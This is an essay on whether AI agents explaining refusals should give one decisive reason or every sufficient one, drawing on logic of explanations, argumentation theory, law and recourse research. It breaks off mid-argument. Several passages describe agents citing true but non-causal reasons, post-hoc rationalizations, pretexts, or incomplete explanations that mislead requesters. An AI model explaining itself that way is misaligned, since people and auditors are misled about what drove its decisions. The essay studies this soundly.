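# Should AI systems give backup justifications or one decisive reason?

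## What it means to give one reason or several

An AI system that turns down a request or makes a decision about someone can explain the outcome by naming the one consideration that settled it, or by listing several and presenting each as enough by itself. People do both, as when a clerk gives one ground for rejecting a form, or a judge gives two in case a higher court disagrees with one of them. Which approach people should want from AI systems depends partly on what a reason is, and the word has several meanings.

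Suppose an AI agent (a language model that can operate other software) handles a company's files, and someone asks it to send one. The agent declines and gives three facts: the requester is not authorised (A), the file contains personal data (B) and the recipient is outside the company (C). It refuses exactly when A holds or B and C both hold, written A ∨ (B ∧ C). Neither B nor C alone is a reason to refuse, because personal data may be shared within the company and outsiders may receive files without personal data.

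### Sufficient, necessary and decisive reasons

A *sufficient reason* is a fact, or a minimal set of facts, that is enough by itself to produce the decision. A is one, and B and C together are another. B and C are also *linked reasons* because they support the refusal only as a pair, so if either fails, the argument based on them fails. A *necessary reason* is a fact without which the decision would change if all other facts stayed the same. Listing every situation in which the agent refuses shows that whether a fact is necessary depends on the case as well as the rule.

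| Facts that hold | Sufficient reasons for refusing | Single facts that are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| A only | {A} | A |
| A, with either B or C | {A} | A |
| B and C | {B, C} | B and C, each |
| A, B and C | {A} and {B, C} | none |

The last row is the case the agent actually faces, and it is awkward because the refusal has strong support but no single fact is necessary for it. If A is removed, the agent still refuses because of B and C. If either B or C is removed, it still refuses because of A. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*, which means that two or more causes are present and each would have produced the result alone.

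Overdetermination is a problem for the idea of a *decisive reason*, the consideration that settled the decision and without which the decision would have been different. If only A holds, A is decisive. If only B and C hold, the pair is decisive. If all three hold, neither A nor the pair is decisive, because the decision would have been the same without either one. This is true even if the agent's software checks authorisation first and stops at the first failure, so that it refuses because of A and never checks B or C. Without A, the software would have gone on to the next check and refused there. Anyone who wants AI systems to give their decisive reason has to decide what the systems should do when no reason is decisive.

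An agent that replies "you are not authorised, and besides, this is personal data going outside the company" gives *stacked reasons*, two or more reasons for one decision, each presented as sufficient by itself. If it offers the second reason in case the first fails, the second is a *backup justification*. The agent's original reply was not clearly either, because it listed three facts without saying how they fit together. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) describes the same problem in credit scoring. A lender's system denies a loan, and an analysis finds that income and loan amount mattered most. The applicant still does not know whether changing one of them would be enough, whether both would have to change, or whether even changing both would fail.

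### The formal version

*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) expresses these ideas in logic. It treats a decision-making system as a Boolean function, which takes a list of yes-or-no features and returns yes or no. A *sufficient reason* is a set of the case's actual features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, with every feature in the set needed for that guarantee. The *complete reason* is all the sufficient reasons joined by "or".

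In their running example, one college admission classifier admits anyone who passed the entrance exam and has high grades, work experience or an earlier application. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are not high. Passing the exam and having applied before is one sufficient reason to admit him, and passing the exam and having work experience is another. The complete reason is that he passed the exam and either applied before or has work experience. Passing the exam is necessary because it is part of both sufficient reasons.

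For the file agent, the complete reason is A ∨ (B ∧ C), and its two sufficient reasons, A and B ∧ C, have no fact in common. The complete reason looks the same as the rule because every fact the rule mentions is true. If only A had been true, the complete reason would have been A. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) works through a decision whose complete reason has the same form, either one positive finding or two others together.

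Darwiche and Hirth allow the word "because" only where a decision has a single sufficient reason. Susan passed the exam and has high grades, but has neither work experience nor an earlier application, so they can say the classifier admitted her because of the exam and the grades. The decision about Greg has more than one sufficient reason, so they would not use "because" there. By this standard, the file agent may not write "I refused because you are not authorised" when all three facts hold. It may write "I would refuse even if you were authorised, because the file holds personal data and is going outside the company", which is the clearest form of backup justification. Darwiche and Hirth define an "even if … because …" statement as correct when flipping the fact in question leaves the decision unchanged and with exactly one sufficient reason.

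Ordinary speech is looser, and most people would accept "because you are not authorised" as a fair answer. But the strict usage is practical, because a requester who hears that answer will expect the file to be sent once they get authorisation, and here it will not be.

The complete reason can also show that a classifier is biased even when the decision being explained is not. Another of their classifiers admits applicants who have good grades and who also passed the exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Sex and hometown are protected features, which should not affect admission. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. Her admission is unbiased because her grades and exam result would have been enough whatever her sex or hometown. But her grades and hometown are also a sufficient reason for admitting her, and Darwiche and Hirth prove that a classifier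 is biased if a sufficient reason for any of its decisions includes a protected feature. In this case, the classifier treats some pair of applicants differently even though they differ only in hometown. An explanation that gave only Lisa's grades and exam result would have been true, but it would not have shown an auditor this bias.

These definitions assume a system that can be written as a logical circuit. Darwiche and Hirth can then compute the complete reason in time proportional to the size of a suitable circuit, even when there are too many separate sufficient reasons to list. This works for some common classifiers. Nobody has such a circuit for a large language model answering in free text, so for AI agents the definitions serve as a standard for what an explanation should get right, not as a way to produce one.

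Necessity needs more care than sufficiency, because no single fact in the file case is necessary for the refusal. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, define necessary reasons as the smallest sets of facts that would change the decision if altered in the right way. For the file agent these are {A, B} and {A, C}. The agent would send the file if the requester were authorised and either the personal data were removed or the recipient were inside the company. Overturning a refusal requires breaking every sufficient reason for it, so each necessary set takes at least one fact from {A} and one from {B, C}. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) restates the general result, which holds for monotonic classifiers. The agent's rule is monotonic because an extra fault never turns a refusal into consent.

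Fernández-Loría and colleagues define an explanation as a set of inputs that changes the decision when changed and has no smaller subset that does so. This definition picks out the same two sets. In their own, simpler example, a bank's system flags a card payment made abroad at a casino, and removing either the location or the type of purchase would have cleared it. Each of those facts is therefore an explanation by itself, whereas in the file case A alone is not an explanation.

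So the same refusal has two different correct explanations. {A} and {B, C} explain why the agent refused, while {A, B} and {A, C} explain what would have to change. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, call these "why" and "why not" questions, and propose nine axioms for answers to the second, which are properties that one might want an explanation to have. The axioms yield five types of explanation in two families. A necessary reason has the form "if it were not the case that E, the decision would have been different", where E is present in the case. A sufficient reason, in their vocabulary, has the form "if it were the case that E, the decision would have been different", where E is absent. For example, if Alice had earned $35,000, the lender would not have denied her the loan.

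One of their theorems shows that no method can always return an explanation that consists of facts of the case and also guarantees a different decision however those facts change. They illustrate this with a toy classifier that picks an outing based on the weather and a friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day, for a friend who likes reading, it picks the cinema. It still picks the cinema if the day is mild, if the friend prefers climbing, or if the day is mild and the friend prefers skiing. Other changes would alter the outcome, but there is no fact or combination of facts for which every change would do so. The difficulty comes from features with three or more values. The file agent's facts are either true or false, so {A, B} and {A, C} both provide the full guarantee.

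Amgoud and Cooper also object to Darwiche and Hirth's earlier notion of necessity, which counts a fact as necessary if it belongs to every sufficient reason. The set of such facts may be empty, as it is for the file agent, and removing it need not change the decision. The objection is sound. Suppose a rule approves a payment whenever two auditors give the same answer. If both say yes, the only sufficient reason is "both said yes", but the payment would still be approved if both switched to no. Darwiche and Hirth had noticed this effect and proved the weaker result that if any necessary fact changes and the decision stays the same, the reasons for it are entirely different.

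This literature uses its terms inconsistently. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that sufficient reasons in Darwiche and Hirth's sense are also called "abductive explanations" and "prime implicant explanations". Amgoud and Cooper use "sufficient reason" to mean an absent fact that would have reversed the outcome, which is nearly the opposite of Darwiche and Hirth's sense. The image-classification paper uses "complete explanation" for a sufficient and a necessary explanation merged into one set, which differs from the complete reason described above. Darwiche and Hirth's sense of "sufficient" is the one that fits an agent giving grounds for what it did.

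Even in that sense, a sufficient reason does not always exist. Darwiche and Hirth prove that every decision has at least one, but their explanations may use any combination of features. In *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) study data such as graphs and strings, where an explanation may use only certain parts of the input. Whether a sufficient explanation exists then depends on the combination of classifier and permitted parts.

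### How several reasons can relate to one another

Logic of this kind deals with facts that either do or do not guarantee a result. Most reasons people give are weaker, and scholars of argumentation have terms for how such reasons combine. *Cumulative Arguments in Artificial Intelligence and Informal Logic* (Walton and Gordon, 2017) describes a linked argument as one in which all the premises must be acceptable to support the conclusion. ICAR's *Linked Argumentation* similarly defines linked arguments as those that suffice only when considered together. In a convergent argument, each reason supports the conclusion independently of the others. The file agent's case has both structures, because B and C are linked and the pair is independent of A.

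A reason can support a conclusion independently without being sufficient for it. Reasons are merely *cumulative* when each one makes the case somewhat stronger. Walton and Gordon give the example of a doctor who sees red spots on a patient's skin, which are slight evidence for measles, and keeps looking for more. Similarly, an agent might refuse a transfer because the request came at three in the morning, from an unfamiliar device, in oddly urgent wording. None of these reasons would be enough alone, and the case might or might not hold without one of them. Reasons also don't always add up. Walton and Gordon borrow an example from the logician Henry Prakken in which heat and rain are each a reason for a jogger to stay at home, but together make for a pleasant run.

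Cumulative reasons are easy to pass off as stacked ones, because a list of five reasons looks the same whether each was enough to justify the decision or all five together were barely enough. The difference has consequences in law. *Evaluating Tests For Reconstructing The Structure Of Legal Argumentation* (1998) points out that parties who challenge a judgment may dispute whether the judge's grounds supported it separately or only together.

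Hitchcock (2014) argues in *The Linked-Convergent Distinction* that whether a reason counts in favour of a conclusion depends on the reason and the conclusion, not on the speaker's intentions or on wording such as "besides" and "moreover". A person or an AI agent can therefore be wrong about the structure of their own argument. For example, an agent might present B as sufficient by itself when the rule also requires C. Hitchcock thinks there may be no fact of the matter about which structure some arguments have, but there is one when the argument rests on a written rule like the file agent's.

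Some reasons cannot all be true. The classic example is in Sigmund Freud's *The Interpretation of Dreams* (1900). A man's neighbour accuses him of returning a borrowed kettle damaged. He answers that he returned it undamaged, that it already had holes when he borrowed it, and that he never borrowed it. "So much the better", Freud remarks, since the man must go free if even one of the three defences holds. This is logically right, but each defence excludes the other two, so anyone who asserts all three has said at least two false things. Later writers call this *kettle logic*. An AI agent would commit it if, when asked for a file, it replied that the file does not exist, that the file is too sensitive to share, and that it sent the file yesterday.

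Lawyers have a respectable practice that looks similar, called arguing *in the alternative*, in which they advance a position together with a fallback in case the court rejects it. A lawyer might argue that a client was somewhere else that night, but that even if he was there, he had no access to the weapon. The US federal rule, which DC Courts' *Rule 8. General Rules of Pleading* reproduces, lets a party state as many separate claims or defences as it has, "regardless of consistency". In 2016 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a trial judge had been wrong to stop a plaintiff from pleading this way. It quoted a standard treatise, which explains that inconsistency need not be dishonest because a party may be in genuine doubt about the facts when it has to file.

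The lawyer's argument differs from the kettle story because "even if" makes the second claim conditional, so the lawyer does not assert that the client was both absent and present. An agent that is in doubt can honestly use the same form: "I have no record that you are authorised; if that is a mistake, I would still refuse, because this is personal data going outside the company." But the parallel with litigation is limited. A litigant pleads before a court that will find the facts, against an opponent with every motive to test each version. The file agent both makes the argument and rules on it, and the person it refuses usually has no hearing at which to find out which version was true.

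### Three things a stated reason can do

The agent's sentence "you are not authorised" may serve any of three purposes, and it can achieve one but fail at another.

Citing A can *justify* the refusal by showing that it was right under the rule. This works if A is true and the rule makes A sufficient for refusing, regardless of how the agent reached its decision. A second justification is harmless here, and useful if A turns out to be wrong.

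A stated reason can also *report the cause* of the refusal, in which case its accuracy depends on what led the agent to refuse. Suppose the agent refused because the file's name resembled names associated with refusals in its training, and only afterwards worked out that A was true. A still justifies the refusal, but reporting it as the cause would be false. In law, a stated reason that conceals the real one is called a *pretext*. US credit law requires something close to a causal report, since lenders must disclose their *principal reasons* for denying an application, meaning the main factors behind the decision.

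Researchers who study language models use several terms to discuss causal reports. A *chain of thought* is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Its position before the answer does not establish that it describes the process that led to the answer. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a stated reason matches what produced the model's answer. A reason can be true without being faithful, as when "you are not authorised" is correct but played no part in the answer. A reason can also be partly faithful if it had some influence, but less than the explanation suggests. A *post-hoc rationalization* is a justification composed for an answer that was already fixed by other means. It may be a good justification, and unlike a pretext in the usual sense, it need not be intended to deceive.

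Third, giving a reason commits the speaker in later cases. Darwiche and Hirth prove that two decisions by the same classifier must be equal if they share a sufficient reason. An agent that gives A as sufficient has therefore committed itself to refusing the next unauthorised requester, however senior or hurried. If it adds B and C as a backup, it also commits itself to refusing to send personal data outside the company even when the requester is authorised. If it later sends such a file on an authorised request, the backup was false as a statement of its rule, and an outsider can discover this without looking inside the model.

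The proof assumes a fixed rule, but a language model may answer the same request differently on another day or after an update. Courts take on such commitments when they decide a case on *alternative holdings*, two or more grounds that are each sufficient alone. Later judges and litigants hold a court to what it wrote, whereas an AI agent may have no record of its earlier reasons unless somebody builds one.

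There are three views on what an AI system should state when it has more than one sufficient reason for a decision, if people are to trust and audit its explanation. The first is that it should commit to a single decisive reason and leave out the rest. The second is that it should state every sufficient reason it has. The third is that it may give several, provided it ranks them and labels the backups as backups.

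## The case for one decisive reason

An agent that gives one reason for refusing, and will reverse the refusal if that reason is wrong, gives its critics only one claim to dispute. The best arguments for this come from people writing about humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Is That Your True Rejection?* (2008), an essay on why people dismiss unfamiliar ideas, looks for the causes that were "decisive as a matter of historical fact". The essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb writes in *Antifragile* (2012) that "by invoking more than one reason you are trying to convince yourself". *Minimalism and Its Limits* (2014), a lecture by a US appeals judge, quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's advice to judges, "saying no more than necessary to justify an outcome". Combined and applied to AI, these make a demanding rule that none of the three sources defends in full: an AI should state the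 reason that settled the matter, stop there, and change its decision if that reason turns out to be wrong.

### If the reason fails and the decision stays

People who rejected Yudkowsky's claims about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, often told him that he had no PhD. He doubted that this was their real reason. He had no PhD when he wrote about human rationality either, and that audience did not seem to mind. If he got one, he expected the same critics to tell him to come back with tenure at a major university. He thought they had quickly rejected his ideas by pattern recognition, because the ideas resembled science fiction or a doomsday cult. They then looked for a justification and stopped when they found one that sounded respectable.

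A false reason wastes the effort of anyone who acts on it. Yudkowsky's example is Eric Drexler, an early advocate of nanotechnology, whose critics asked for technical details and a doctorate. Drexler spent six years supplying both, and as far as Yudkowsky had heard, none of those critics changed their minds. This is a single secondhand anecdote, but the test it illustrates doesn't depend on it. If the decision stays the same without a reason, that reason was not decisive.

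With an AI agent the test takes minutes instead of six years. Suppose the file agent refuses a request and gives only the reason "you are not authorised". An auditor can grant the authorisation in a copy of the system and repeat the request. If the agent now refuses because the file contains personal data, its first answer was at best incomplete.

Suppose instead that the agent had given its backup reason from the start. When the authorisation comes through, the agent still refuses, as it predicted. But it would also have refused if the file's name were the actual cause. The result fits an honest agent and a rationalizing one equally well, so the auditor learns little until they remove the second reason too.

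Yudkowsky had explained a year earlier, in *The Bottom Line* (2007), why further reasons may add no support to a conclusion. In his example, one of two sealed boxes contains a diamond, and various unreliable signs suggest which. The boxes' owners bid for a clever arguer, who writes at the bottom of a page that the higher bidder's box holds the diamond, then fills the space above with every sign in its favour and leaves out the others. The page is therefore evidence only of who bid more. A curious inquirer instead lists all the signs first and then works out a probability of 85%, which would have changed if the signs had been different. Yudkowsky argues that the process that chose the conclusion determines how reliable it is, and that arguments added later cannot improve it. A driver who looks for reasons not to fix squealing brakes is really following the rule "never repair anything expensive",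 and those reasons make the driver no safer than the rule does.

If the file's name triggered the agent's refusal, citing A, B and C afterwards does not make the agent better at picking out files it should withhold. Citing A alone would not either, so this objection applies to any late reason, whether the agent gives one or several. It also goes too far if it means that late reasons carry no information. dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, replies that a convincing case for a false claim is usually hard to make, so finding a convincing case is some evidence for the claim. The file agent cannot truthfully mention personal data unless the file contains some, and if it does, that fact helps to justify the refusal no matter when the agent thought of it. Another reply, *Against the Bottom Line*, focuses on how well the original process tends to work, which for an AI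 agent means its record of right and wrong refusals. Yudkowsky himself meant the essay as a caution for one's own thinking. He warned that "my opponent is a clever arguer" is also a clever argument, and that it is probably still daytime even if the world's cleverest arguer points out that the sun is shining.

### When everything points the same way

Several reasons for one conclusion can also arouse suspicion because they agree too well. In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (2016), Gregory Lewis imagines Oliver arguing that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says that she cares mainly about human welfare, Oliver replies that giving to the opera is best for that too.

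Lewis argues that the option that scores highest on one measure almost never scores highest on an unrelated one. Even if the measures are related, it is uncommon for the same option to score highest on both when there are many options. People who run fast also tend to throw far, but elite athletes train for one at the expense of the other. Many options are also nearly as good on the first measure, and by chance one of them will probably do better on whatever else affects the second. Oliver's claim is therefore more likely to be the result of bias than luck. Lewis is similarly suspicious of the claim that a vegan diet is best for animals, the environment, health and taste. He finds it much more plausible that the diet is best for animals, generally better for the environment and health, and worse on taste.

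He adds a sign that people can look for in themselves. They accept a new consideration that should matter a great deal, but their conclusion stays the same and they find "ancillary reasons" for what they were already doing. He admits to having argued this way himself. He also says that a biased speaker may be right, and that Eleanor should usually keep talking to Oliver.

The argument does not apply well to the file agent's original refusal. Lewis is concerned with claims that one option among many is *best* on several counts. The agent has only two options, to send the file or not, and claims only that each ground is *enough* to refuse. Lewis himself notes that agreement is unsurprising when there are few options or the measures are closely related. Problems with a request do tend to occur together. For example, someone outside the company is also less likely to have authorisation. *Convergence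 thesis between longtermism and neartermism* disagrees with Lewis even on his own subject, arguing that it would not be surprising if the best ways to help people in the far future were also best by the standards of those who do not give the far future special weight.

His sign of bias applies better to AI agents. If an agent cites A for refusing and raises B and C only after the requester obtains authorisation, it has learned a fact that should have mattered and found new support for the same answer. An agent that adds that the refusal is also in the requester's own interest sounds much like Oliver.

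*Swimming in Reasons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the phrase "for many reasons" as a warning sign in itself. If each consideration were equally likely to favour either side, the chance of ten in a row favouring a given side would be about one in a thousand, so a one-sided search is a more plausible explanation. The post also lists innocent explanations, including a common cause. For example, a job applicant who smashes furniture, howls at the moon and strangles kittens has given an employer many reasons not to hire him, but they all stem from the same underlying problem.

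Taleb says that anyone who has more than one reason to hire an employee, marry someone or go on a trip should not do it. He thinks obvious decisions need only one reason and people look for a second when the first has not persuaded them, so he treats the second as a sign of doubt, not as a flaw in itself. He presents this as a habit he noticed in himself, not as a research finding. His rule applies only to doing things, so an agent with three reasons to send the file should hesitate, but the rule is no objection to having three reasons not to send it. Several reasons also do not always indicate doubt. A pharmacist who turns away a forged prescription for a recalled drug has two good reasons and needs no persuading.

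### A reason as a commitment

The arguments so far concern how a decision came about, but Frederick Schauer focuses more on what happens afterwards. In *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009), as in his 1995 article "Giving Reasons", he argues that a reason is almost always more general than the decision it supports. A man who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he will carry one whenever rain is forecast. If he says he gives money to Oxfam because it helps feed starving children in Africa, a friend may ask him to support another charity that does the same. He can refuse, perhaps because he has no money left, but he now has to explain why. Schauer compares giving a reason to making a promise, because other people rely on it.

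Courts do not always keep such promises. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the US Supreme Court refused to let courts enforce property agreements that excluded buyers by race, reasoning that private discrimination becomes the state's own act when the state enforces it. Applied consistently, that reasoning would also have covered racially restrictive wills and some trespass claims, but the Court was unwilling to go that far. Lawyers call a decision "unprincipled" when the court will not follow its own reason in the next case.

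Schauer's argument is about how broad reasons are, not how many there should be. To use it to support giving a single reason, defenders of that practice need to add that a commitment is worth more when it is hard to abandon. An agent that gives five sufficient reasons can drop any one of them without losing support for its conclusion, even though it has formally made five commitments and bound itself more tightly than an agent that gives one.

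Suppose that on Monday an agent refuses to send a file for five reasons, each presented as sufficient, and one is that the request came outside office hours. On Thursday a director asks for another file at midnight, nothing else is wrong with the request, and the agent sends it. When someone points out the inconsistency, the agent can withdraw the office-hours reason as a mistake and still have four reasons for Monday's refusal. It could withdraw three more and the refusal would still stand. An agent that had given office hours as its only reason would have to refuse the director or admit that it had turned away Monday's requester without a good reason.

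This argument has an advantage over Yudkowsky's because it works even if the stated reason did not cause the decision. Schauer doubts that most judicial opinions are candid reports of how judges decided. The legal realists, a school of scholars he discusses, held that judges often know what outcome they want before they find the law to support it. A reason found this way still constrains the court in its next case. Likewise, if an agent refuses because of a file's name but cites A, then A still constrains the agent in its next case.

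The comparison with courts is weak because an agent faces no consequence for contradicting itself unless its operator compares its reasons and treats a contradiction as a fault. There is also less evidence than one might expect that written reasons constrain even judges. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, note that people expect written reasons to keep judges closer to legal rules, but that earlier studies had not examined whether they do.

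### Deciding no more than the case needs

Every reason commits the speaker, so a cautious speaker will give few. Sunstein (1996), in *The Supreme Court 1995 Term Foreword*, gives a qualified defence of offering only the narrowest rationale that a court's outcome needs, which he calls decisional minimalism. This saves work and makes errors less likely and less serious. John Roberts, later Chief Justice of the United States, put the idea more strictly in a separate opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *PDK Laboratories Inc. v. United States Drug Enforcement Administration* (2004), writing that a court must not decide more than it needs to. Kovvali points out in *The APA's Call for Judicial Minimalism* that the statute governing judicial review of US government agencies also requires courts to decide legal questions only "to the extent necessary to decision".

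The file agent can easily establish A by looking up a name in a list. It can be much harder to tell whether a file contains personal data, for instance if someone has removed the names but left the dates of birth. An agent that stops at A doesn't have to settle that question, so it can't add a false statement about the file to a correct refusal. It also avoids telling a person with no right to the file what sort of information is in it.

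Minimalism alone cannot justify the one-reason rule, because giving no reason is even more minimal. Law & Liberty's *Against Judicial Minimalism* makes this objection about courts, and adds that narrow rulings leave citizens unsure of their rights. Schauer has also argued that the Supreme Court, which decides few cases, owes lower courts more guidance than minimalists would give. A defender of the rule therefore needs to argue from the value of commitment that AI systems should give at least one reason, and from the harm of error that they should give no more.

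*Judicial Minimalism in the Lower Courts* (2022) argues that narrow rulings suit lower courts better than the Supreme Court, partly because lower courts have heavier workloads. The federal appeals courts handle nearly 50,000 cases a year, while the Supreme Court decided 57 argued cases in its 2020 term. An agent applying a company's rule to thousands of requests looks more like a lower court, and the people who write the rule are better placed than the agent to announce general principles. But a litigant who loses in a lower court can usually appeal, while someone whose request the file agent denies may not be able to.

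Sunstein has come to doubt minimalism as a general policy. *Problems with Minimalism* (2006) concludes that a general preference for narrow rulings is no easier to defend than one for rules, because narrow rulings can leave other people with hard decisions and may produce more errors. An agent that gives only one reason for refusing a request can likewise burden the requester, who may get authorised and come back only to hear about objections B and C.

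### What an auditor could check

If the agent gave only A, an auditor would have three things to check. The table shows what the auditor would find if the agent followed its rule.

| Question | Procedure | Only A holds | A, B and C all hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is A true? | Look up the requester in the access list | Yes | Yes |
| Is A enough? | Look for unauthorised requests that the agent granted | None found | None found |
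| Did the refusal depend on A? | Grant authorisation in a copy of the system and ask again | The agent sends the file | The agent still refuses |

Now suppose the agent was really reacting to the file's name. If only A holds, the last check exposes this, because the agent refuses when it should send the file. If all three facts hold, an honest agent and one reacting to the name both refuse, and the auditor must change something else to tell them apart. A single reason is therefore easiest to audit when the decision had only one. A language model's answers can also vary between attempts, so the auditor should ask many times before drawing a conclusion.

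### When no single reason was decisive

The last column of the table shows the main difficulty for this view, which readers of Yudkowsky's essay raised at once. The economist Robin Hanson commented that there doesn't have to be one "true objection", since many factors can combine into an estimate. Another reader added that more than one factor might be decisive by itself.

Hanson's case is easier to answer. An agent that blocks a transfer because of the hour, the unfamiliar device and the urgent wording can give all three as one reason, if it says that they were sufficient only together. Overdetermination is harder, because an agent asked for *the* decisive reason must either choose one arbitrarily or say that its decision depended on a reason when it did not. Having that choice also lets the agent offer a pretext, because it can always pick the most presentable of several true reasons.

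A defender can appeal to Yudkowsky's phrase "as a matter of historical fact". If the agent's software checks authorisation first and stops there, A produced the refusal, and a log of the checks can prove it. But this changes the meaning of "decisive", since the refusal would have happened without A. A language model may have no such sequence of checks to consult, so researchers have to test whether a stated reason affected the answer.

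Another reply is that several reasons often share a source, as the job applicant's do. The two grounds here do not, and a label broad enough to cover both, such as "company policy", would be too vague to test.

The most practical reply is to take the choice of reason away from the agent. The operator publishes an ordered list of grounds, and the agent must cite the first that applies. The requester then also learns that no earlier ground applied. For example, if authorisation comes before data protection on the list, an agent that cites personal data going outside the company is also stating that the requester was authorised. The requester may still have to come back once for every ground on the list, but the agent can warn them that other checks may apply without asserting that any would fail.

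An agent that follows no fixed list could say that no single reason settled the matter. That would be honest, but the requester would not learn what to fix.

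## The case for stating every sufficient reason

If the agent states every reason that was enough for refusing, the requester learns what to fix. The file agent has two such reasons: the requester is not authorised, and personal data in the file would leave the company. The basic argument for giving both is that an explanation that omits one misleads anyone who acts on it, even if it is true.

### Refused twice

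Suppose Maya, who works in sales, asks the agent on Monday to send a customer file to an outside consultant. The agent answers, "I can't send this because you are not authorised." Maya spends two days getting approval and asks again. This time the agent answers, "I can't send this because it contains personal data and the consultant is outside the company." She asks whether that reason already applied on Monday, and the agent says it did.

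The agent told Maya nothing false, but she took Monday's answer to mean that approval would get the file sent, as almost anyone would. The agent's own rule implied that it would not. A complete answer would have been: "You are not authorised, and I also can't send personal data outside the company. You would need approval, and you would have to either remove the personal data or choose a recipient inside the company." Maya could then have fixed both problems at once, or decided that sending the file wasn't worth the trouble.

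Holding back the second reason also makes an honest agent look dishonest. Maya can't tell it from an agent that invents a new objection whenever the old one fails. If it had said on Monday that approval would not be enough, she would know it had not made up the second reason on Wednesday.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) found the same failure when language models explained decisions made under real rules. In one case, a family applying for US public housing has assets over $100,000 and owns a home it could live in. Either fact bars it from admission, but the model Gemma-4-12B told the family only about the assets. If the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, it would be denied again because of the home.

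Arunkumar V turned seven sets of rules, from software access control and US benefits, into programs that give an exact decision for any combination of facts. Twenty language models explained denials. An explanation passed if changing the facts it cited could reverse the decision without changing the person's request. In six of the seven systems, for at least 95% of the denials that had several reasons, an explanation that gave only one correct reason could not pass, whichever reason it gave. In the seventh, the reasons shared a fact, so changing that fact defeated all of them.

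Denials with more than one reason may be common. They make up 2,176 of the 3,108 combinations of facts that lead to a denial of food assistance in the study's version of the rules, although real applicants may be distributed differently. For these denials, the smallest models gave a way to reverse the decision in 23% to 70% of their explanations, and the most advanced ones in 92% to 99%. Asking for every rule that caused the denial raised the rate by 14 to 61 percentage points for every open model that had scored below 90%. When Arunkumar V instead asked three models to say what the person should change, the rate barely moved.

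The study also bears on auditing. Three language models judged the explanations for correctness and gave 84% to 89% of them a score of 4 or 5 out of 5. Those scores hardly distinguished the explanations that offered a way out from the rest. When Arunkumar V asked instead whether acting on the explanation would work, the best judge distinguished the two groups very well. An auditor who checks only whether a stated reason is true would have approved the agent's answer to Maya on Monday.

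### What the person can do next

Researchers call a person's ability to obtain a different outcome *recourse*. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes recourse, which aims to change a future decision, from contestability, which aims to change a past one. Maya needs the full list of sufficient reasons for both. To get the file next time, she has to change a fact in every reason, and to show that Monday's refusal was wrong, she has to disprove a fact in every reason. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes a philosophical argument for treating recourse as a lasting ability to reverse such decisions in many circumstances, which is worth more than escaping a single decision.

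In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) examine what happens when a decision-maker highlights some facts and withholds others. A lender might say "had you earned $5,000 more, we would have approved the loan", or list the main factors that counted against the applicant, as US credit law requires. They argue that such explanations help people only if four assumptions hold, and that these assumptions often fail.

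One assumption is that each fact corresponds to something a person can do. An applicant who needs a higher income may change jobs, which resets her length of employment, and the lender may turn her down again for that. The second is that the lender can use its own data to compare unlike facts. A year in a job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's, so the two lenders would advise the same person differently. The third is that the decision has no bearing on the rest of the person's life, but someone who needs a new job for its health insurance will not keep her old one just to get a loan. The last is that the model is stable, gives only yes-or-no answers and always treats a higher value of a favourable trait as better. Lenders retrain their models, set interest rates as well as approving loans, and may use a model that scores two to four years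 in a job above five.

The job-changer's case shows that a complete list of reasons for refusal may still be incomplete as advice. Her length of employment may have counted in her favour, so the list would omit it, but she also needs to know what she must not change.

A lender that leaves facts out has to choose which ones. It may give the advice it thinks best for the applicant, which is paternalistic, or the advice that leads her to the interest rate most profitable for the lender. To choose well for her, it would need to know about her health, family and plans, and collecting that information would invade her privacy. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender has to intrude on people's lives to respect their choices.

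They do not recommend that lenders disclose everything, because a model may use so many facts that a complete list would overwhelm the applicant, and a lender that shows enough alternatives may reveal the model itself. They propose that lenders disclose how they generate explanations, that lawmakers consider requiring lenders to act in applicants' interests, and that researchers study what people do with the explanations they get. Their argument supports completeness mainly by showing that someone has to decide what to omit, and that this person may have interests of their own.

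A longer list of reasons does not help someone who cannot change the decision by acting on them. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) warns of "reasons without recourse", where a lender names important factors but the applicant cannot get a loan by changing them.

### Understanding before recourse

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, argue that explanations should not put recourse first. In their example, a bank denies a 65-year-old a loan. The applicant would have received it if they had been five to ten years younger, or if they had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 a year more, but age weighed most in the decision. An explanation designed for recourse mentions only debt and income, since nobody can become younger, so the applicant never learns that their age counted against them.

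Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue that such advice shifts responsibility from the institution to the individual. After a fire in a block built with illegal flammable materials, a landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had owned no furniture and installed fountain walls. A system can also generate thousands of true statements about what would have changed a decision, so a company can search for the ones that suit it. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare this to researchers searching their data until something looks statistically significant. They want developers to register in advance how they will produce explanations, and then stick to those methods.

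This is a strong objection to giving only actionable reasons, but not to giving all of them. Suppose the two changes in the loan example are the only ways to reverse the decision, and neither lower debt nor higher income would be enough alone. The bank then had two sufficient reasons, age with debt and age with income. Both include age, so stating either one would reveal that age played a part.

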